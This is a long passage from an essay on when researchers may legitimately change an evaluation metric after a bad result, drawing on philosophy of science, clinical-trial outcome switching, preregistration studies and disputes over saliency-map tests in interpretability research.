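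In a dispute about metrics, the claim about the method belongs to the hard core, and the assumption that a particular score reflects that claim belongs to the belt. The test is then whether the change of metric predicts anything new. The Lexicon team's explanation about symptoms, doses and worry makes predictions beyond medical advice. If it is right, Lexicon's best single entry should also lose to a probe on other composite topics, such as legal advice, but not on simple ones, such as mentions of dogs. Nobody would expect that pattern just because detection is a bad test, so if it appears, the team has learned something about the model. If Lexicon also loses on dogs, and the team answers that "dog" must really be three concepts, its defence is degenerating.

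The criterion can reject a reply that later turns out to be true. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against those further away. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody observed this shift until 1838. In the meantime, Copernicans could correctly say that the instruments weren't good enough, but they couldn't confirm this, so it would have sounded like an excuse. The criterion can also be too generous, because a clever team can find a plausible argument for almost any metric. The argument therefore needs to produce predictions that are then tested.

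### Saying what would count as failure

A relevant metric that the team chose in advance may still be so easy that nearly everything passes. Popper saw this problem in Alfred Adler's psychology. In 1919 Popper described a child to Adler, who at once explained the case by feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory would say that both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue. Popper couldn't think of any behavior that the theory would fail to explain. His remedy, given in a footnote, is to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the theory.

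A calculation shows what this is worth. Suppose that a reader gives a method a 30% chance of being good. The method then passes a lenient test, which good methods pass 90% of the time and useless ones 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44.$$

Now suppose that it passes a strict test instead, which good methods pass 70% of the time and useless ones 5% of the time:

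$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86.$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, known as the likelihood ratio, which is 1.8 for the lenient test and 14 for the strict one. The strict test is much more informative, even though good methods fail it more often. But a team that just wants a pass has reason to prefer the lenient test, because on these figures it has a 62% chance of passing that test and about a 25% chance of passing the strict one.

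Showing the team's ten best steering examples would be a lenient test. A dictionary with 50,000 entries will probably contain ten that work, so the test would be hard to fail. For a stricter test, the team might draw 200 entries at random and require at least 70% of them to change the output as their labels predict. The team would publish that threshold before running the test.

The team also has to accept the result. Suppose that each time its method fails a strict test, the team finds a reason to try another, up to a total of fourteen independent tests. A useless method would then pass at least one of them 51% of the time, while a good method almost always would. The likelihood ratio drops from 14 to about 2, so the strict tests become nearly as uninformative as the lenient one.

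Mayo counts data as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have found the claim false if it were false. Of the strict and lenient tests above, only the strict one comes close to being severe, since 95% of useless methods fail it. But Mayo would object to judging the evidence by likelihood ratios. In their usual form, these compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, so they are the same whether a researcher proposed the favoured hypothesis beforehand or constructed it to fit the data.

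Her objection has force here. Suppose that good methods pass each of eight independent metrics 90% of the time and useless ones 5% of the time. If the team commits to one metric and passes, the reader's probability that the method is good rises from 30% to 89%. If the team runs all eight and reports one that it passed, the probability rises only to 56%, because a good method would almost certainly have passed at least one, but a useless method would have done so 34% of the time. The reader can still use a likelihood ratio, but it has to account for everything the team did, including the metrics it left out of the paper.

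In practice, the pass rate of useless methods has to be measured. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, urge researchers to ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a hypothesised mechanism is absent. They suggest testing methods on systems whose design is known, and they want predictions to at least differ from those for an untrained model. The Lexicon team could build dictionaries for several untrained models and run its steering test on them, since passing would be little evidence in Lexicon's favour if half of those dictionaries passed too.

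Promising to accept failure can be a mistake. A Newtonian who had sworn to give up the theory if a planet left its predicted path would have given it up over Uranus, whose deviation was caused by an unseen planet. Mercury's orbit also deviated from the theory, but no unseen planet was the cause. Astronomers knew of the problem for decades and kept Newton's theory until Einstein replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to do so. Accepting failure should therefore mean that a team stops asserting the claim and reports the failure as evidence against it. The team can still work on the method, because the strict test fails 30% of good methods, so one failure only lowers the chance that the method is good from 30% to 12%.

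### Does it matter when someone thought of the argument?

A serious objection to the timing criterion is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. If the argument that steering is a better test than detection is sound today, it was also sound before the Lexicon team lost.

Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about a question closely related to this objection, which is whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has other reasons behind it, which give it weight, and that a lucky guess gains nothing from having come first. In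 *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself.

Some cases support them. One of Mayo's examples is a teacher who averages a list of students' test scores. The teacher builds the claim about the average entirely from the data, and would have reached a claim that fitted the data whatever the scores had been. The claim is still as well supported as a claim can be, because the teacher has no choices to make in calculating the average.

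The best reply comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the jumbled sequence, then predicts heads for the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 results in writing before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same theory and the same evidence, but most people would trust only the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, so that person almost certainly has some method that works. The timing matters because it is evidence of how the person made the prediction.

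Marc Lange varied the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem about equally credible when they predict the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. Timing matters less when we can judge the reasoning ourselves. This seems to me the right way to settle the dispute for metrics too, and it favours keeping the timing criterion for now. If the Lexicon team could prove that detection with a single entry is invalid, nobody would need to ask when it found the proof. But arguments about interpretability metrics usually rest on guesses about how models store concepts, which outsiders can't easily check. Peter Lipton's work on accommodation is another reason for caution, because people who adjust a theory to fit awkward data may believe the adjustment is natural when their colleagues can see that it isn't.

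Scientists do behave as if the timing of a prediction is informative. *State of the field*, a review of why novel predictions matter, quotes the view that lying about having predicted a result would be like fabricating data. There would be little point in lying about this if readers gave no weight to whether a result had been predicted.

The objection also fails to separate the argument for a metric from Lexicon's score on it. Suppose the team tries eight metrics, all valid but noisy, and reports the one on which Lexicon did best. That score will be too high on average, however good the argument for the metric is, because the best of eight scores is likely to be one that noise has raised. A second run would probably give a lower score. So even if Mill and Keynes were right about arguments, readers would still need to know how many metrics the team had tried and what it knew when it chose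 between them.

### When a team meets only some of the criteria

The eclipse, the missing shift of the stars and the orbit of Uranus show that none of the criteria is strictly necessary. A team that doesn't meet one of them leaves a specific doubt open, but it can often resolve that doubt in another way.

If a team has a good argument for its metric and has said what score would count as failure, but chose the metric after seeing the results, it can repeat the test on a new model. It can also report every metric it tried, so that readers can apply a stricter threshold to each. With eight independent metrics, a useless method has a 5% chance of passing at least one if its chance of passing each is about 0.6%. If the team chose the metric before seeing the results and argued for it well, but never said what would count as failure, critics can still work out how often useless dictionaries pass.

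A missing independent argument for the new metric is the hardest gap to repair. Without one, a team that commits to a metric in advance, names a failing score and beats it has learned something about its dictionary, but nobody knows whether the result has anything to do with the concepts the model uses. The argument therefore comes closest to being indispensable, but on its own it only gives the team a good reason to run an experiment. An early choice alone, or a failing score alone, shows that the team was careful in one respect, but readers learn nothing new about Lexicon from it.

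In all these cases the 81% remains evidence against the original claim. It may still count against the claim when the team meets all three criteria, since a good steering score doesn't explain a bad detection score. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo argues that severity describes how well somebody has tested a particular claim, and that no test is severe in itself. A strict steering test can be a severe test of the claim that turning up Lexicon's entries changes the output as their labels predict. It is a much weaker test of the claim that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses, because a dictionary could steer well with its entries and still miss most of those concepts. To set the old result aside, the team must also show what went wrong with detection.

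### Critics and the first metric

Coming first doesn't make a metric more trustworthy, because critics can also be lucky or selective. If a good dictionary has a 90% chance of passing on any given topic, and critics test it on eight independent topics, it has a 57% chance of failing on at least one. So if the second group tested eight topics and published only the one about medical advice, its result would be weak evidence against Lexicon.

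The other criteria apply in the same way. The critics need to justify allowing Lexicon only one entry, and they should have said what score would satisfy them. Without that, we can't tell whether they would have accepted a score of 95% or moved on to a harder topic. Critics who answer every success with a new test are also moving the goalposts.

When the critics' test fails the criteria, the team is entitled to discount the result without proposing its own metric. But this only removes one piece of evidence against the team's claim, which the team still has to support.

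### The reversal question

A further question for everyone is whether they would have raised the same objection if the result had been good. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but the record often contains clues. The Lexicon team may have reported detection scores in earlier papers, when they were flattering, or accepted detection as a test when a rival dictionary failed it. If the team now withdraws its past successes at detection, that is a good sign, because it is applying the objection even where doing so weakens its own results.

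An embarrassing answer means that the team's confidence in the objection is weak evidence that it's right, so somebody with less at stake should check it. The objection may still be right, because people look harder for faults in a test that has gone against them and sometimes find real ones.

Before accepting a change of metric, a reader can ask the following questions, and should ask critics the same ones about the metric they chose:

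1. When the team chose the new metric, could it have known or guessed the result?
2. How many metrics did it try, and has it reported them all?
3. What is wrong with the old metric, and what evidence is there for this besides the bad score?
4. Does the explanation predict anything that nobody has checked yet?
5. How often would a useless method pass the new metric?
6. What score would make the team stop asserting its claim, and did it publish that score before running the test?
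7. Would the team have raised the same objection if the result had been good?

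## What other sciences learned from fixing outcomes in advance

Clinical researchers have faced these questions for decades. A drug trial records many things about its patients. Before it starts, the researchers should name one or a few of these as the primary outcome (or primary endpoint), by which they will judge the drug. They write this choice into the trial's detailed plan, called a protocol, and enter it in a public register that dates every change. Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the planned ones without telling the reader. It is the medical version of an undeclared metric switch, and outsiders can detect it by comparing the published outcomes with the registered ones.

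### What the audits found

In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared trial protocols with the journal articles that followed. The ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had protocols for 274 randomised trials in their 1994 and 1995 files, and 102 of those trials had led to an article. Chan and colleagues identified 3,736 outcomes in the protocols and articles. Of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article, 51 (62%) had omitted, demoted, promoted or added at least one. None of the articles mentioned a change to the protocol.

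Such changes to primary outcomes favoured statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, in 16 of the 51 trials. They favoured non-significant results in 14 trials, 11 trials had some of each, and the direction was unclear in 10. So these changes don't show that researchers generally favoured significant results. The evidence of bias is clearer across all outcomes, not only primary ones. The odds that researchers reported an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high if a result about a treatment's benefits was significant, and 4.7 times as high for results about harms. An odds ratio of 2.4 would result, for example, from reporting 71% of significant outcomes in full but only 50% of the others.

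Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents for all 42 trials showed that they had. After receiving a list of the missing outcomes, some explained why they had left them out. For outcomes about benefits, the most common reasons were lack of significance, space and clinical importance. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* surveyed researchers from other trials and found the same three reasons. The last is close to the Lexicon team's reply that detection was the wrong test. It may be true, but these researchers had thought the outcomes important enough to measure.

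When Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) ran a similar audit in *COMPare*, many countries already required registration by law, and hundreds of journals had endorsed a common standard for reporting trials. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the last plan from before the trial began, and counted a changed outcome as correct if the article declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 articles needed a correction. The articles reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes as primary outcomes, and only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes at all. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per article without declaring them as new.

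The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at both said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, though they had found room for unplanned ones. Editors at the *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the register, though this had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* had a better argument. In their experience, planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor or wrong, and prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". But the standard that Goldacre's team applied allows changes as long as authors declare and explain them.

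A companion paper by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), also titled *COMPare*, examines the researchers' replies. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters. Some wrote about how hard trials are to run, or said they had not meant to manipulate anything. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, replied that it had fixed its outcomes before unblinding, when no one yet knew which patients had received which drug. Goldacre and colleagues objected that the trial had already started. The PATHWAY-2 team is right that people who haven't seen the results can't choose an outcome to fit them, but readers could only give the team credit for this if the article described the change. The trial also had several conflicting sets of outcomes on file in two registers and a protocol, which is a problem because a team with several plans can usually point to one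 that it followed.

The figure of 58 in 67 doesn't show that 87% of trials reached misleading conclusions, because Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any change was justified. They also counted each time point as a separate outcome, so repeated questionnaires in one trial produced 21 undeclared outcomes. They added two outcomes to their own audit after it had begun, and said so in the paper.

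### When researchers may change an outcome

Under the usual guidance, the legitimacy of a change depends almost entirely on whether the decision is independent of the trial's data. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, assesses this by asking where the information that prompted the change came from, whether anyone has reviewed the interim results, and who is making the decision. Evans considers the last question the most important. Anyone who knows the results should take no part in the decision, which can exclude even the independent committee that monitors a trial for safety.

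Evans is strict about what counts as knowing the results. Even pooled figures can reveal something about them, because if a trial compares two groups and the overall response rate is very high, at least one group must be doing well. A doctor who has watched a few patients improve may also sense how the trial is going. By this standard, the Lexicon team's informal experience with steering would also count as knowing the results.

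One of Evans's examples shows that a late choice of outcome can still be independent of the results. The researchers in a trial of cholesterol-lowering treatment after bypass surgery deliberately began without a primary outcome. They planned to compare scans of the patients' arteries taken at the start and five years later, so they had five years to choose a measure before any results existed. In another of his examples, aspirin appeared to prevent heart attacks among American physicians but looked unlikely to affect total mortality, the primary outcome. The US drug regulator refused to approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because the researchers hadn't named them as the primary outcome. If the benefit was real, following the rule kept an effective treatment from being approved for that use.

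Researchers who name a vague outcome in advance can still choose what to report. Evans gives the example of a trial that lists "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells, as its outcome. The researchers could report the count at week 24, the change since the start, how many patients' counts doubled, or how many rose by at least 50 cells. "Steering success" leaves the Lexicon team at least as much choice.

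Anyone who changes an outcome should amend the protocol and the register, and explain the change in the article. Journals' standard for this is CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials that dates from 1996. Its previous version asked researchers to report changes to outcomes, with reasons. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* introduced the current, broader version. According to the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, item 10 covers important changes of any kind after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason".

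The guideline gives a model example in which a monitoring board, without knowing who received the drug, noticed that too few patients were dying for the trial to detect an effect on deaths. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes the same change in CAPRICORN, a trial of the beta-blocker carvedilol after heart attacks. The steering committee added a combined outcome, death or admission to hospital for heart problems. It then divided the trial's 5% allowance for false positives, giving 4.5% to the new outcome and 0.5% to deaths alone. Carvedilol made no clear difference to the combined outcome, but fewer patients died in the carvedilol group (p = 0.03). That result met the original threshold of 0.05 but not the new one of 0.005, so the committee is unlikely to have made the change knowing how the drug was doing.

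*The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* also describes a leukaemia trial whose researchers afterwards changed the primary outcome from complete remission to time until the disease progressed. They said they changed it because the response rate in one treatment group was significantly lower. The change fails Evans's test because that response rate was one of the trial's own results.

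Researchers can also agree in advance on the conditions for changing an outcome. In ISCHEMIA, a trial of treatments for narrowed heart arteries, the 2012 protocol let an independent panel change the primary outcome if fewer patients than expected in the two groups combined had heart attacks or died of heart disease. The rule was sensible, but outsiders learned of it too late to be reassured. *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* complains that the full protocol appeared on the public register only in February 2018, a month after the register showed the new outcome and less than a year before the trial was due to end.

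### The remdesivir trial

ACTT-1 tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in patients with Covid-19. On 29 April 2020 Anthony Fauci, director of the US institute that ran the trial, announced that patients on the drug had recovered sooner. Critics soon found that the trial register had listed a different primary outcome until 16 April. KevinMD's *Are there reasons to doubt remdesivir* (2020) called the change "a red flag in research", and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (2020) criticised Fauci for not mentioning it.

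When enrolment began in February, the researchers testing remdesivir for COVID-19 planned to compare patients on day 15, on a scale from being at home without limitations to death. According to *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, they replaced a seven-point version of this scale with an eight-point one on 20 March. Two days later, when 72 patients had enrolled, statisticians who did not know which patients had received the drug proposed using the time to recovery instead. The team finalised the change on 2 April but did not update the register until two weeks later. NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery* reports that enrolment closed on 19 April and that the monitoring board reviewed the results on 27 April.

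ACTT-1 does well on timing, despite how the register looked. The trial team says the statisticians knew no results, and the dates make this easier to believe. On 22 March, only patients enrolled in roughly the first two weeks had reached day 15, so a forbidden look at the data would have revealed little. The change does less well on Evans's question about who decided. The institute made the final decisions, but employees of the drug's manufacturer took part in discussions of the protocol, and an outside committee would have been a better choice.

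The argument for the new outcome also came from outside the trial. Doctors were learning that Covid-19 could last longer than they had thought, so a comparison on day 15 might miss a later difference between the groups. This reason would have held even if remdesivir had been useless. But it is a better argument for following patients longer than for measuring recovery. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* reports that in a later trial, ACTIV-1, two drugs did not shorten the time to recovery but did reduce deaths. The new outcome could therefore mislead someone who mainly cares about survival.

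The team specified a statistical test for the time to recovery and kept the day-15 comparison as the most important secondary outcome, so readers could see how the drug did on both. The final report, *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues), gives a median recovery time of 10 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo. The odds of a better score on day 15 were 1.5 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9). By day 29, 11.4% of patients on remdesivir and 15.2% of those on placebo had died, a difference that could still have been due to chance. The drug would have succeeded on either recovery time or the day-15 comparison, so we can't know whether the team would have accepted a failure.

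So ACTT-1 meets the timing criterion, largely meets the independent-argument criterion, and meets the failure criterion as far as anyone could test it. Its main fault was updating the register late, which made a defensible change look suspicious. But it set a good example by reporting the old outcome next to the new one. If the Lexicon team switches to steering, it should keep the 81% in the same table as the steering result.

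Even a change with an external cause can create a statistical problem. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) considers trials in which researchers check the original outcome several times and stop early if the drug looks good. If such a trial stops early partly through luck, and the researchers then switch to a correlated outcome, the same luck will probably have improved the new result too, so the usual threshold is too lenient. In a simulated example with a correlation of about 0.7, the new outcome had to exceed 2.09 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. ACTT-1 avoided this problem because nobody had analysed the results before the change. An interpretability team has the same problem if it keeps adjusting a dictionary until it does well on one metric and then reports a correlated metric.

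### When the chosen outcome is the wrong one

Researchers can choose an outcome in advance, report it faithfully and still be wrong about what it means. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, reasonably believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief by counting deaths.

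Every patient tried the drugs before the main comparison, and the researchers enrolled only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. By the old measure, treatment had already succeeded in everyone enrolled. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

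Irregular heartbeats predicted death among patients in general, but suppressing them would not necessarily prevent it. The beats may have been a symptom of damage that the drugs didn't treat, while the drugs did harm in some other way. Researchers often justify interpretability metrics with the same kind of correlation. For example, low training loss tends to go with interpretable latents, but a change to the method could lower the loss without making the latents more interpretable.

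Preregistering a trial of arrhythmia suppression would not have helped, because the drugs would have easily passed. The researchers had to switch the metric to survival, which was closer to what patients cared about. CAST is therefore also an example of a good metric switch, and the drugs' defenders had little reason to object to survival as an unfair test.

### What preregistration changed

Preregistration means making a dated record of hypotheses, outcomes and decision rules before seeing the results. Two comparisons suggest that it makes positive results less common in the literature. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary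 outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register their primary outcomes in advance, 2 (8%) found one.

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to call that outcome primary, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level. This fits the idea that earlier researchers picked their outcomes after seeing the results, but Kaplan and Irvin could not observe whether they had. All the later trials were registered, so the effect of registration can't be separated from everything else that changed over time. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add a benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising drugs first.

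The second comparison comes from psychology and concerns registered reports. For these articles, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

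A short calculation shows why 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share $\pi$ of the hypotheses are true, a study detects a true effect with probability $w$, and false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, the expected share of positive results is

$$P(\text{positive}) = \pi w + 0.05\,(1-\pi).$$

With $w = 0.8$, a common target when planning studies, the share of supported hypotheses cannot exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. A share of 44% would require only about half of them to be true. Psychologists must therefore have been leaving failures unpublished, adjusting their analyses or hypotheses until they found support, or running far more sensitive studies than most people believe.

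We can't tell from the calculation how much of the gap is due to the registered report format. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications of earlier work, and 39% of these found support for their hypotheses, compared with 50% of the 30 original studies. The replications therefore explain only a little of the gap, but the original hypotheses may also have been riskier than usual. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise of publication, and the promise might account for most of its effect.

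Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Most of these researchers had no promise of publication. Van den Akker and colleagues expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered group, but found neither. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size they needed. This comparison wasn't randomised either, but it makes the drop from 96% to 44% hard to attribute to a dated plan alone.

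### Departures from the plan

A plan can't constrain researchers much if they can depart from it unnoticed. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 early studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. In one study the researchers disclosed every departure, and in nine they disclosed none.

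Some departures from a preregistered plan improve a study. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five reasons for departing from one: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing details, a false statistical assumption, and a false background hypothesis on which the test relied. He asks how each departure affects the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. A departure can reduce severity, because it gives researchers a chance to steer the result, but raise validity, because the planned analysis would have answered the question badly. Lakens thinks researchers may reasonably accept that trade-off if they explain it. Other departures increase severity, such as collecting more data than planned, if the reasons for doing so are unrelated to the results.

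Suppose the Lexicon team has committed to the strict steering test, in which 140 of 200 random entries (70%) must work, and only 120 do. The team then discovers that a software fault turned 40 of the entries down instead of up, and that five of these counted as successes. Without the faulty entries, the score is 115 out of 160, or 72%, which is a pass. The planned score is less valid because it includes entries that were turned the wrong way. But the team looked for faults after a failure, and might not have looked after a pass. The loss of severity is small if a log from before the scoring identifies the 40 entries, but large if the team had to identify them by inspecting the outputs. In either case, the team should report both scores, and the best remedy is to run the 40 entries again.

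In one prominent case, researchers who were trying to show the value of rigorous methods failed to follow these rules. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, described a project in which four laboratories tried to replicate one another's new findings, 16 in all. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited this to practices such as large samples and preregistration. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the article in November 2023 and retracted it in September 2024.

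The editors upheld concerns, first raised by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, that the article misstated which hypotheses the project had been designed to test. They also found that the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article said they had. According to the retraction note, the researchers selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data and reported both incompletely. The note contains no allegation that anyone invented data or that the 16 findings were false. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other concerns.

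The project had begun as a study of why effects sometimes shrink when scientists repeat an experiment. Its individual experiments had preregistered plans, but those plans did not cover the headline claim about replicability, which had its own metric. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by preregistering the score for each of ten tasks but deciding only afterwards how to combine the scores into a verdict on the method. The 86% figure also could not show that the rigorous practices caused the success, because the project had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without them.

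### Is preregistration the right remedy?

Some critics think preregistration doesn't address the underlying problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that psychology's main problem is weak theory. If a theory clearly implies a prediction, anyone can derive it, so writing it down beforehand hardly matters. Writing down one prediction from a theory loose enough to fit many results doesn't make the theory more precise. The claim that Lexicon finds the concepts a model uses is loose in this way. It doesn't imply that 70% of the entries should steer well, so the team could miss its own threshold and still maintain the claim.

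Szollosi and colleagues are right that a plan can't supply the missing argument that the score supports the claim. But their conclusion doesn't follow for fields with weak theories, because researchers there have the most freedom to choose a flattering analysis. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) argue that preregistration is a skill that improves with practice, and that even an imperfect plan helps if researchers disclose where they departed from it. Trying to write down a prediction can also show a team that its theory doesn't make one.

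Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, object to the reasoning behind many reforms. They show that researchers can sometimes validly test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, though reformers often say otherwise. A statistician who knows how the data led to the hypothesis can sometimes allow for it, for example by applying a stricter threshold after choosing the best of eight metrics. They also point out that preregistering a badly specified analysis doesn't make it valid.

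However, the correction works only if the statistician knows what the researchers did. The threshold for eight metrics is wrong if the team tried twenty and forgot about twelve. In Chan's survey, 42 of the 49 researchers who responded gave a false answer about their own unreported outcomes. Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, defends preregistration on the modest ground that it lets other people judge how severe a test was. A complete log of every analysis, or a test that an independent group runs on new data, could serve the same purpose. Preregistration usually takes less work than either, but somebody still has to compare the plan with the paper, and the editors who rejected Goldacre's letters were unwilling to publish such comparisons.

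## Two earlier disputes: saliency maps and attention weights

Interpretability researchers were arguing about failed methods years before sparse autoencoders became popular, and they had no trial register or equivalent to show what anyone had planned. Two well-documented disputes were about saliency maps, which mark the pixels said to drive a model's decision about an image, and attention weights, which some models assign to the words of a text. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) traces both disputes through similar stages, from researchers adopting the method as an explanation to experiments casting doubt on it. In both cases, other researchers replied that the experiments were flawed.

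### Randomising a model to test its saliency maps

The simplest saliency map is the gradient. For each pixel, it measures how much a slight change would alter the score for a class, such as a species of bird. Gradient maps look speckled, so researchers invented variants. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the calculation runs back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Nobody knew what the correct map for a given decision looked like, so researchers often chose between methods by visual appeal.

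Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map that explains a model should change when the model changes. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the map of an image for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map of the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
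4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps are the same, they can't explain what the network learned about how images relate to labels.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixels, one that kept the sign of each value (whether the pixel counts for or against the class) and one that ignored it. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise and got scores of almost exactly zero on all four.

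Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with a coarser map. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. For a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, for example, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and random weights. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

Whether integrated gradients failed the test depended on the measure. The correlation computed on signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The other three measures stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues had not said what score would count as failure, which hardly mattered for guided backpropagation but left the result for integrated gradients unclear.

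They also ran a classical edge detector, which uses no model, and its pictures strongly resembled some of the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, concluded that people find edges meaningful, so these methods gave "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true.

### Signs, tasks and noise

The dispute about signs began before *Sanity Checks* appeared. Adebayo's group had reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected in *A Note about* that the group had ignored the signs and had counted pixels to which integrated gradients assigns zero simply because of the chosen blank image. After they corrected both problems, the maps for the two networks were uncorrelated.

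Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent the method they were defending, and they fail the timing criterion because they chose their analysis after seeing a bad result. But their argument doesn't depend on that result. A pixel that counts against a class is different from one that counts for it, and a zero that the blank image forces gives no information about the network. Their corrected correlation could also have stayed high. When Adebayo's group then reported results with and without signs in *Sanity Checks*, the signed correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero. The correction was warranted, and the critics' own data supported it. It didn't help guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same by either measure. It also didn't address the problem of viewers seeing a bird in a map from a random network, and Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that the effect on viewers needed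 more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to it, but a random network may respond to it too, because there is nothing else in the picture. Two similar maps could then both be right, and the similarity would be due to the task instead of the saliency method. In their notation, $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The effect of the model on the map is

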